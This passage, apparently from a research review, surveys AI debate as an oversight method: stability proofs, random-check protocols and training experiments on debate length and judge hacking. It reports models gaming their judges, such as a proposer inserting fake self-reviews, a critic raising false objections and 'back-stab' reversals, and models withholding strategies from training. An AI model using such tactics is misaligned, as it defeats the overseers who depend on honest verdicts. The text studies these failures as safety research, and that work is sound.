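A dishonest estimator could now defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on every part. Suppose a claim is true only if nine parts all hold, and they do. The estimator can again give each part a one-in-nine chance of being the false one and conclude that the claim is certainly false. The honest prover can detect the error, but the estimate for whichever part it picks is off by only 11 percentage points.

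Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose nine studies test a drug, and we want to know whether most support it. If six do, at least two of those six must be wrong to overturn the result. To make that look certain, an estimator must always treat two of the six as wrong, which gives each a one-in-three chance of being wrong if the errors are spread evenly. So ρ is 3. If the estimator gives each study only a 10% chance of being wrong, it can give the conclusion at most a 30% chance of failing. If only five of the nine studies support the drug, one error is enough to overturn the result, so the estimator needs to give each of the five only a 20% chance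 of being wrong, and ρ is 5.

The last two columns of the table show ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. This is roughly how many debates training needs before it gets a useful signal, ignoring constant factors.

| How the nine parts decide the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Debates, 3 levels | Debates, 6 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 9 in favour | 5 | 1.8 | 6 | 34 |
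| Majority, 6 in favour | 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| Majority, 5 in favour | 1 | 5 | 125 | 15,625 |
| All 9 must hold | 1 | 9 | 729 | 531,441 |

The bottom row is no better than having a critic pick parts at random. In the top row, six levels require about 34 debates, barely more than three levels require in the row below it.

Adding levels to a debate also lowers the minimum average reward that an honest prover can count on. The reward at stake grows by a factor of ρ at each level, so that an estimator caught lying late loses more than it gained early. In a three-level debate with ρ equal to 3, the stakes rise from 1/81 for the opening answer to 1 for the final human judgement. The honest prover's minimum average reward is 1/81 in this debate and falls to 1/2,187 with six levels.

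The bound on the estimator's computation also grows, increasing about eightfold with each part added to a split, so splits must have only a few parts. This is a drawback because claims that rest on many pieces of evidence tend to be the most stable. Adding a level while keeping the error rate fixed also multiplies the bound by roughly ρ², or nine when ρ is 3.

The proof shows that well-trained debaters give correct answers except in a small share of cases, provided the prover can answer every part and its arguments are stable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are true, which is safe but unhelpful. The current theorem dates from July 2026, when three new co-authors corrected a mistake in the original definition of stability.

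The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training will find it. The procedure that constructs the estimator needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

### Checking a part at random

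The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes both limitations for the same class of stable arguments.

In this protocol, Alice splits her claim into parts and states whether each is true. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of the argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that part. At the end, a human judges a single part.

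Bob can catch a lie without knowing where the flaw is by choosing claims at random. If Alice falsely claims that six of nine studies support a drug, at least two of those six claims must be false, so Bob has at least a one-in-three chance of picking a false one. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, so his chance of catching a lie over d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ equal to 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, and Bob would need about 3,070 repetitions to catch a false answer 95% of the time. If each split had 99 parts, checking the whole argument would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

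This worst-case guarantee holds for each question separately. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other side does. That could matter for staged training, because each side's opponent keeps changing as both learn. The paper argues that training is easier in such games, but includes no experiments.

It also proves that no protocol can resolve deep, fragile arguments with far fewer judgements if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. To be right at least 90% of the time, any such protocol needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d judgements, or about 819 in the example.

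The proofs assume that the human at the bottom never makes a mistake, and deeper debates make this assumption harder to satisfy. If the human wrongly rejects one true part in 1,000, an honest Alice would lose at least once in 3,070 repetitions about 95% of the time, just as a liar would. Counting losses instead of looking for a single one wouldn't help much, since a liar might be caught in only one debate in 1,024.

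### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has one billion parameters and is very small by current standards. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and checked the final claims several times, taking a majority vote.

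Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In every round, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the larger models' labels. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning only once every five rounds, so it received at most about 20 updates.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model hardly changed. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage. An 8-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 rounds, and its reward stayed near zero.

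Guan and Hou write that the agents fell into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Their measurements fit the simpler explanation that the prover barely changed. They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they list small models, limited computing power and noisy labels among the study's limitations. The debates were shallow, and none of the tests involved obfuscated arguments.

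The study therefore gives little evidence about whether the protocol can work with capable models. It does show that a debater needs some basic skills before the incentives can have any effect. If a prover can't split a claim into relevant parts, the estimator has nothing sensible to assess and the rewards become noise. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator on good splits first and letting the two sides adapt to each other later. A designer could combine this curriculum of skills with one of increasing depth.

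### What a guarantee needs besides the game

Even a perfect set of rules is only one part of an argument that a trained system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch such an argument, called a safety case, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre, on tasks that would take a person one to three weeks. They worry it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

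The safety case has four main claims: training has made the agent good at debate, being good at debate means being honest nearly all the time, the agent stays honest once it is in use, and the few errors that remain can't cause a disaster.

The first claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. A model might deliberately avoid trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it, and its reward would then level off before it had learned to play well. In a staged curriculum, a designer could mistake this plateau for readiness for longer debates. One possible check is to hold the proposer fixed and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, there is less reason to suspect that the critic has left strong objections untried. Buhl and colleagues regard the lack of reliable exploration guarantees as a major gap.

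The second claim holds only if the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments and the human input is good. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, because debaters can learn to exploit them. In mathematics, researchers can compare human judgements with known answers. In other subjects, they can check for known biases but may miss unknown ones.

Some truths may also have no argument that a judge can follow. A researcher who has seen many similar projects may know that a new one will fail, but justifying that intuition step by step could take an enormous argument. Barnes and Christiano had the same worry about experts in general.

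To support the third claim, the company regularly retrains the agent while it is in use, based on debates that assess all of its answers and actions. This keeps the error rate low but not at zero, so whether the fourth claim holds depends on the setting. If an agent takes 200 actions with an error rate of 1%, about two will be bad. That is tolerable if serious sabotage would take 20 bad actions, but not if it would take one. Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

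### Conditions for adding a level

None of these theorems deals with staged training, but they suggest that before making debates deeper, a designer should check that the honest side can answer every part that could come up at the new level. As the factoring example shows, a model that can defend a claim as a whole may be unable to defend each part, so its record in shallower debates isn't enough.

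The argument must also be stable enough for the number of debates the designer can run. Each extra level multiplies the number needed for a useful signal by ρ. With about 1,000 debates per useful signal, a designer could go three levels deep when ρ is 9, six when it is 3 and eleven when it is 1.8. To go deeper with the same number of debates, the debaters would need to lower ρ by finding more stable ways of splitting their claims. Raising the turn limit alone would leave ρ unchanged, and the number of debates needed would soon become too large to run.

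The judge must also become more reliable as debates get longer. When ρ is 3, a random check might catch a lie in only one of 27 debates with three levels, and one of 729 with six. A judge that is wrong 1% of the time could still provide a usable signal at three levels, but at six its mistakes would outnumber the lies it caught by about seven to one.

Words must also keep the same meaning from one level to the next. Cross-examination guards against shifting definitions, but Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. A designer would therefore have to add a consistency check.

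Many correct arguments will fail the stability condition however carefully the debaters split them. A mathematical proof is invalid if any step is wrong, so its ρ is as large as its number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof checker such as Lean verify the mathematical parts and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

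## What happened in experiments when turns were added?

Experimenters have varied the length of debates since 2018, when Irving and colleagues ran a digit game in which two players take turns revealing pixels to a judge. Going from four pixels to six raised the honest player's win rate by less than 4 percentage points when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, but from 59.7% to 74.4% when it did not. The commitment rule made more difference than the two extra turns, adding about 25 percentage points to the honest player's win rate in the four-pixel game.

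Irving and colleagues used a search program to choose moves instead of training the players. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and used the fixed judge to score them. The results therefore show what strong players can do in four or six turns, but not how hard it is to learn to play that well. The game also helped liars because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not point to the dark gap that shows a 5 is not an 8.

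### People reading one or two rounds of argument

The first studies with written arguments were less encouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each side made one statement of up to 500 characters, backed by one to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments did not help them further.

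Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was too short. The two writers had worked independently, so neither had answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this by adding a counter-argument from each side, again with quotations. This time they used 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, and gave them five minutes per judgement.

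Judges who saw only the quotations answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Those who also saw the arguments answered 72.8% correctly before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after them. When the bonus scheme strongly discouraged guessing, the share of correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the second round for judges who saw the arguments. It rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, for judges who saw only the new quotations. None of these factors had a significant effect on accuracy.

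These judges could search the story themselves, so a debate had less to add. Michael and colleagues later got better results by hiding the story from their judges altogether.

People have also gained from debates of several rounds that involved no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. Each side made three statements of up to 100 words. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while a consultancy of the same length brought no gain. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Every debate had three rounds, so the experiment can't show whether people needed all three.

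### More rounds between language models

Other experimenters varied the number of rounds, where a round is one statement from each side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Weaker judges, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, became significantly less accurate after the second round. The experimenters took this as a sign that the side with the wrong answer grows more persuasive as a debate goes on. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found no benefit from extra turns in either debate or consultancy.

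Most of these debaters had no training in debate, so they may have had nothing useful to add after the first round. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provides some evidence against this explanation. The experimenters trained one model for single-round debates and compared it with their two-round debaters. Judges were equally accurate in both formats, although they saw less of the story in the single-round debates.

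All these studies measured judge accuracy, as did Elasky and colleagues, who found that rebuttals changed hardly any verdicts. Proposer accuracy matters more for training, and the effect of an extra turn on the two can differ. The turn might not change verdicts with current debaters, but it might stop a proposer in training from learning a trick that would have worked without it. Experimenters have to train the debaters to test this.

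### Adding a critic to a training run

Kenton and colleagues added turns in their runs on competition mathematics. They call their three formats A, AB and ABA, after the order in which the proposer (Alice) and the critic (Bob) speak. The frozen judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below this level and soon surpassed it.

The training method reduces the credit-assignment problem. For each problem, it picks one turn at random and keeps everything before it fixed. The model then writes several versions of that turn, and each version leads to its own ending and verdict. Only the chosen turn affects the update. If two rebuttals follow the same solution and critique and one receives a higher reward, the method credits the rebuttal for the difference.

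Adding a turn reduces the share of examples that train the proposer's solution, from about half in the AB format to about a third in ABA. The designers keep only the solution once training is over, so each added turn means less practice at the skill they want, unless they train for longer.

The table gives the peak accuracy of the proposer's answers on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
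|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and the answer key. The difference is only two percentage points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

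After the peak, accuracy stayed close to its highest level with a critic, but fell without one even as the reward kept rising. This matters more than the two-point difference because a designer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and could easily train past it.

Kenton and colleagues traced the decline to the judge. They measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge that accepts 65 of 70 correct answers and 20 of 30 wrong ones is right 75% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.34. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer when there was one.

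Without a critic, the proposer learned to mislead the judge by adding imaginary reviews of its own work, written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these reviews when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. One problem concerned a secretary who always types the letter on top of the pile, and asked in how many orders the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The proposer assumed that the ninth and last letter would always come first after lunch, although it could have arrived later or been typed already. It then filled the rest of its solution with claims that the critic had found no errors and that the judge would find the logic clear, and the judge accepted the wrong answer.

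With a critic, this behaviour did not appear late in training, though the proposer still took unjustified shortcuts. In one debate, the proposer worked out a lower bound for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic explained why it could not in a single critique of fewer than 100 words, which was enough for the judge to reject the answer.

### What a third turn added

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, letting the proposer reply to the critic gave no advantage. Kenton and colleagues attributed this to the judge already performing well after two turns.

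The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Every turn now helped, and both the judge's performance and the proposer's accuracy held up best with three turns, less well with two and worst with one. Three-turn training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as two-turn training with the standard judge.

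With a third turn, the weakened judge still got worse, at about the same rate as the standard judge in two-turn debates but from a lower starting point. The critic still bluffed, and the proposer answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations, which was not what the designers had hoped for. But the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had after two turns, when the critic's bluffs easily swayed it.

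Some of the gain may have come from giving the proposer the last word, and Kenton and colleagues report no four-turn run that would help rule this out.

Their task may also understate what longer debates can do, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A flawed argument can reach a correct answer, so a judge who accepts that a step is wrong may still have to solve the problem to know who should win. In the theory of debate, by contrast, finding one false step is enough to decide who wins.

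### Why the critic needed a word limit

The two-turn results depended on keeping critiques short. Kenton and colleagues found that without a word limit, the critic dominated and accuracy collapsed. To prevent this, they stated a limit in the prompt and deducted more from the reward the further a critique or rebuttal exceeded it. The limit did not apply to the proposer's solution or to either side's hidden reasoning.

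Accuracy was about the same with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues think the critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

Instructions did little to restrain the critic. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because it got no reward for conceding. It ended up behaving just like a critic prompted to argue against every solution.

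The same happened when the prompt asked the proposer to give wrong answers on purpose. At first it made deliberate mistakes, and once wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer, but training brought it to about the same peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues note that telling a model to mislead is a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

Word limits can also let a wrong answer win, because the critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Adding turns and allowing longer statements are therefore separate decisions in a curriculum. In these runs, two turns were already too many if the critic could write as much as it liked in the second.

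### Were the debaters still learning?

In self-play, the proposer's win rate can stay at 60% because neither side is learning or because both are improving equally fast. Kenton and colleagues told these cases apart with cross-play, in which a debater from one point in training faces opponents from slightly earlier and later points. If a later proposer beats the same critic more often, the proposer has improved.

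Each debater faced opponents saved up to 5% of the training run earlier or later. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%, which is also when accuracy levelled off. After that, neither got consistently better. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared, although comparisons over such short intervals could miss a slow cycle.

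To find out why the critic stopped so early, the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the answer key. In one version, the critic was rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones, and its reward rose only slowly.

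The critic could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers much faster than it could learn to convince the judge they were wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change. More turns might help if the verdicts were too hard to change, but the researchers didn't test this.

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the single-player training with a fifth of the problems. When the reward came from the answer key, the model did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, but this gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. They conclude that skill at persuading a judge, including by exploiting its errors, transfers to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. The judge probably has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If the same holds between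 stages of a curriculum, the tricks that debaters learn in short debates may survive the move to longer ones better than their honest skills.

### Choosing among many arguments instead of training

A training run is expensive, and its result depends on many technical settings. The research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Instead of changing a model's weights, the experimenters had it write many arguments and selected those that did best with the judge. For a debate with a proposer and a critic, the procedure has five steps:

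1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. A weaker model reads each solution with one critique and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is the proposer's score.
3. For each solution, the procedure simulates drawing several critiques at random and keeping the one that gives the proposer the lowest score. The average of these lowest scores is the value of the solution.
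4. It then simulates drawing several solutions and keeping the one with the highest value.
5. The experimenters check how often the chosen solution is actually correct.

Suppose the judge gives a wrong program a score of 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. Without a critic, choosing the program with the higher score selects the wrong one. If a critique lowers the wrong program's score to 0.2 and the correct one's to only 0.7, the same procedure selects the correct one.

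Picking the best of more solutions puts more pressure on the proposer to win, as longer training would. The experimenters can calculate the effect from existing solutions by ranking N of them from worst (1) to best (N). The chance that the best of n random draws has rank r is (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being the best one drawn and the second has a 15% chance, compared with 2% each for a single draw.

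A third turn adds 20 rebuttals to each critique, which brings the total to about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. A fourth turn with 20 versions would raise the total to about a million calls per question. The method is therefore practical only for very short debates.

### When the rebuttal helped and when it hurt

Arcadia Alignment's main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. The experimenters chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in 5% to 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

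With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's approval raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on the programming problems, even though the judge approved of more solutions. Adding a critic reversed this decline and generally improved on selection by the judge alone.

Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. The proposer also won more often on Lean, so the rebuttals were helping wrong proofs pass. The experimenters don't explain the difference. Perhaps the judge could check a claim about a program or a grid against something it could see, while a claim that a Lean command completes a proof is hard to check without running the command. The prompt also forbade the proposer to concede, so it had to defend wrong proofs as firmly as correct ones.

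Extra turns also give the models more room to reason, which alone could improve the answers. To test this, the experimenters gave a proposer with no critic as much room to reason as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on code and puzzles, but the proposer alone did better on Lean.

Selecting the strongest of ten critiques instead of using a single one made almost no difference to average accuracy, and the same was true of rebuttals. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a great deal, but keeping only the most damaging one added little, except on code when the proposer could reply.

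The average combines results that differed between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics helped because they found inputs on which the program failed. On another problem, no critic could find such an input, and selecting for damaging critiques lowered accuracy.

One of the published examples also shows a weakness of selecting arguments that win. The proposer gave a formula for the average number of steps in a random walk. In the simplest disputed case, the walk starts in the middle of a row of three points and ends once it has visited both ends. The formula gives 6. A weaker critique also calculated 6 and agreed with the formula, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the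 other takes four steps on average. The winning critique was right that the formula fails but wrong about the number. If the formula had been correct, a critique with the same arithmetic mistake could have won just as easily.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than having no critic, or worse. The two results may be compatible. Selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions applies only mild optimization pressure on each question and can't teach the proposer a trick that works on all of them. In a long training run, the proposer has time to learn what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment's researchers acknowledge both limits of selection and suggest that stronger critics may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit weaker ones.

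Their debaters also had no hidden reasoning. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and then found that they were not flaws. By the time they reached the real flaw, the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that could reason before writing might have used its turn better.

### What separates the useful turns from the others

The table compares the effect of added turns across the main experiments.

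| Experiment | What the experimenters added | Judge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Two more pixels | Image classifier | Honest side won more often |
| Parrish and colleagues | Counter-arguments | People with access to the story | No significant change |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | Third to sixth rounds | Language models | No gain, and a loss for weaker judges |
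| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Second round | Language model | No change |
| Kenton and colleagues | Critique | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Higher and more lasting accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | Rebuttal | The same | No gain in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues | Rebuttal | The same, weakened | More lasting accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment | Rebuttal on code and puzzles | Qwen3.6-35B | Higher accuracy |
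| Arcadia Alignment | Rebuttal on Lean proofs | The same | Lower accuracy |

In the experiments that measured proposer accuracy, adding the first critique helped most consistently. This favours starting a curriculum with two-turn debates, because without a critic the proposer can learn tricks that a critic would expose.

Later turns seem to help when the judge still needs them and can check what they contain. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could work through a critique without seeing the reply, but their weakened judge could not. On Lean proofs, the judge may have needed help but been unable to tell a good rebuttal from a bad one. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have had the same trouble in long debates. This explanation was devised after the results were known, and the experiments differ in their tasks, models and measures, so it is a hypothesis to test on the judge in question.

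A weak judge is therefore not enough reason to lengthen debates. Both judges were weaker than the debaters, but the weakened Gemini judge gained from a third turn while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost accuracy after the second round. However, the Gemini judge could read all of the mathematics it was judging, the critiques and rebuttals were limited in length, and the debaters had trained for the format.

Longer debates can also slow learning. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy recovered more slowly in training runs with longer debates.

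These experiments all compare debates of fixed length rather than lengthening them during a training run. Wells and colleagues (2026) did the same, training debaters in separate two-turn and four-turn runs. In Kenton and colleagues' three-turn runs, the proposer could reply to the critic from the start of training, so the critic never had a period when its bluffs went unanswered. In a staged run, by the time the third turn was added, the critic would have learned to rely on having the last word. The proposer's rebuttal might then be more useful, because there would be more bluffs to expose, or it might come too late to change what the judge rewards.

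## What happens when debaters improve and the judge does not?

Lengthening debates as debaters improve makes sense only if better debaters give the judge more useful information. They may instead get better at judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. A frozen judge never corrects its errors, so a trick debaters discover early stays available for the rest of training.

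### Early evidence that stronger debaters help

Through 2024, the evidence was mostly encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and each defended an assigned answer. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge chose the correct answer more often. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultants improved, but Julian Michael pointed out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so it was unusually easy to exploit.

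*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covers nine sets of two-choice questions, six of them with no text hidden from the judge. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but the gain was smaller. One test let the AI choose which answer to defend, as a proposer does in training. In consultancy, the judge was equally likely to believe the AI whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, where the AI faced an opponent, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

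Unlike those two studies, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used the judge's verdicts to train the debater. The debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts so that its confidence matched how often it was right. Before self-play, the debater won 31% of its debates against versions saved at other points in training. Afterwards it won 67%, and judge accuracy had risen by four percentage points. Training consultants also made them more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

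The debaters improved largely by using more evidence. After training, they quoted 96% more words from the story, while 98% of the quotations in a trained consultant's second speech were repeated from its first. The debaters' skill also carried over to a judge they had not trained with, an untrained GPT-4o. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which had apparently learned what convinced one particular judge.

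Answering the opponent mattered much less. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The experiment therefore shows that trained debaters find better evidence, but a staged curriculum also needs them to expose each other's mistakes, because that is how longer debates are supposed to help. The experimenters also assigned the answers, so the result can't show whether training makes a proposer more accurate.

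### A critic that learned to defeat correct answers

Wells and colleagues (2026) let the proposer choose its own answer and hid nothing from the judge. The proposer solved problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and the critic attacked the solution. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B in another.

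They compared four kinds of training:

- **Answer key:** the proposer earns a reward when its answer is correct.
- **Judge alone:** the judge sees only the solution.
- **Two turns:** the judge sees the solution and a critique.
- **Four turns:** the proposer then gives a rebuttal, and the critic a final response.

The critic speaks last in both debate formats. Each training step used 64 problems with eight debates on each, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250. The published results come from a single random seed.

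The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, training with either debate format did better than training with the judge alone and worse than training with the answer key, as Wells and colleagues had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the results of the four kinds of training were hard to tell apart, because this judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start.

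Meanwhile, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps in the four-turn run with the Llama judge, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly and by less.

The transcripts show why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly insisting that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In four-turn debates it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, which Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. The proposer has nothing to rebut when its rebuttal comes, and no turns left after the attack. This tactic is impossible in a two-turn debate, so the two extra turns gave the critic a new way to mislead the judge.

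### Why the proposer improved anyway

Wells and colleagues suggest that the proposer still did best by giving its best solution, even when it would probably lose. Training compares attempts at the same problem, so correct solutions only need to win more often than wrong ones.

Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. The rejections do weaken the training signal. If four of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the judge rejects all eight about a third of the time, and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. If the critic improves until the judge rejects everything, the proposer stops learning.

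Someone who cares only about the proposer's solutions might accept this, as Wells and colleagues note. The judge also erred mostly by rejecting correct answers, which is less harmful than accepting wrong ones. But a designer without an answer key would see only that the judge was accepting fewer solutions, and could not tell whether the proposer was getting worse or the critic more misleading. Training also teaches the critic, which in self-play is the same model as the proposer, to habitually claim errors that don't exist. This makes it useless for checking answers later.

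There are also reasons to be cautious about the gain in accuracy. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B had nearly mastered MATH before training began. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to work within the limit. Wells and colleagues also spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the judge alone, and had not yet tested a critic that doesn't learn.

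Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and their judge held up much better. Their word limit on critiques is one likely reason. They think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions.

### Changing what the critic earns

In both experiments, the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution. If the judge sometimes accepts false objections, a critic that always objects therefore earns more than one that concedes. Speaking last makes false objections safer because nobody can answer them.

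Wells and colleagues propose a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. How large it must be depends on the judge. Suppose a false objection wins a reward of 1 in 30% of debates, and the proposer exposes it in another 50%. The critic does better by conceding if the penalty exceeds 0.6. If the proposer can convince a weaker judge only 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 3. A penalty that large could also deter the critic from raising true objections, since the proposer may persuade the same weak judge that they are spurious.

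They also propose that both sides write their final statements at the same time, so the critic would lose the advantage of seeing everything the proposer has to say before making its last attack. But the critic could still save its main objection for its final statement, and the proposer would have to guess the objection to answer it. Wells and colleagues don't know whether such repairs will eventually produce a robust protocol or each one will expose a subtler failure.

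### Is it the judge's ability or the gap?

Judge hacking may depend on the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters. In that case, a weak judge could be safe for early debaters and would need replacing only as they improve. If hacking depends instead on the judge's own ability, a weak judge is unsafe from the first stage.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) compared these explanations in an experiment that did not use debate. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. A frozen judge read each solution and assigned the reward without an answer key. Wang tested twelve combinations of model and judge.

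Wang measured how badly a model had fooled its judge by how far the judge had moved from its initial error rate towards accepting every wrong answer. For example, the largest Qwen judge at first accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers and later accepted 47%, which is 37% of the way from 16% to 100%.

The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 33% of new problems before training. Ability is the probability that the judge, before training, scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

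| Judge | Ability | Steps until 30% fooled | Later level | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 82% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 85% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 98% | 9% |

Across all twelve combinations, the models fooled more capable judges less deeply (correlation −0.69). Within each family, the larger judge resisted better. Across families, size alone is a poor predictor of resistance, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

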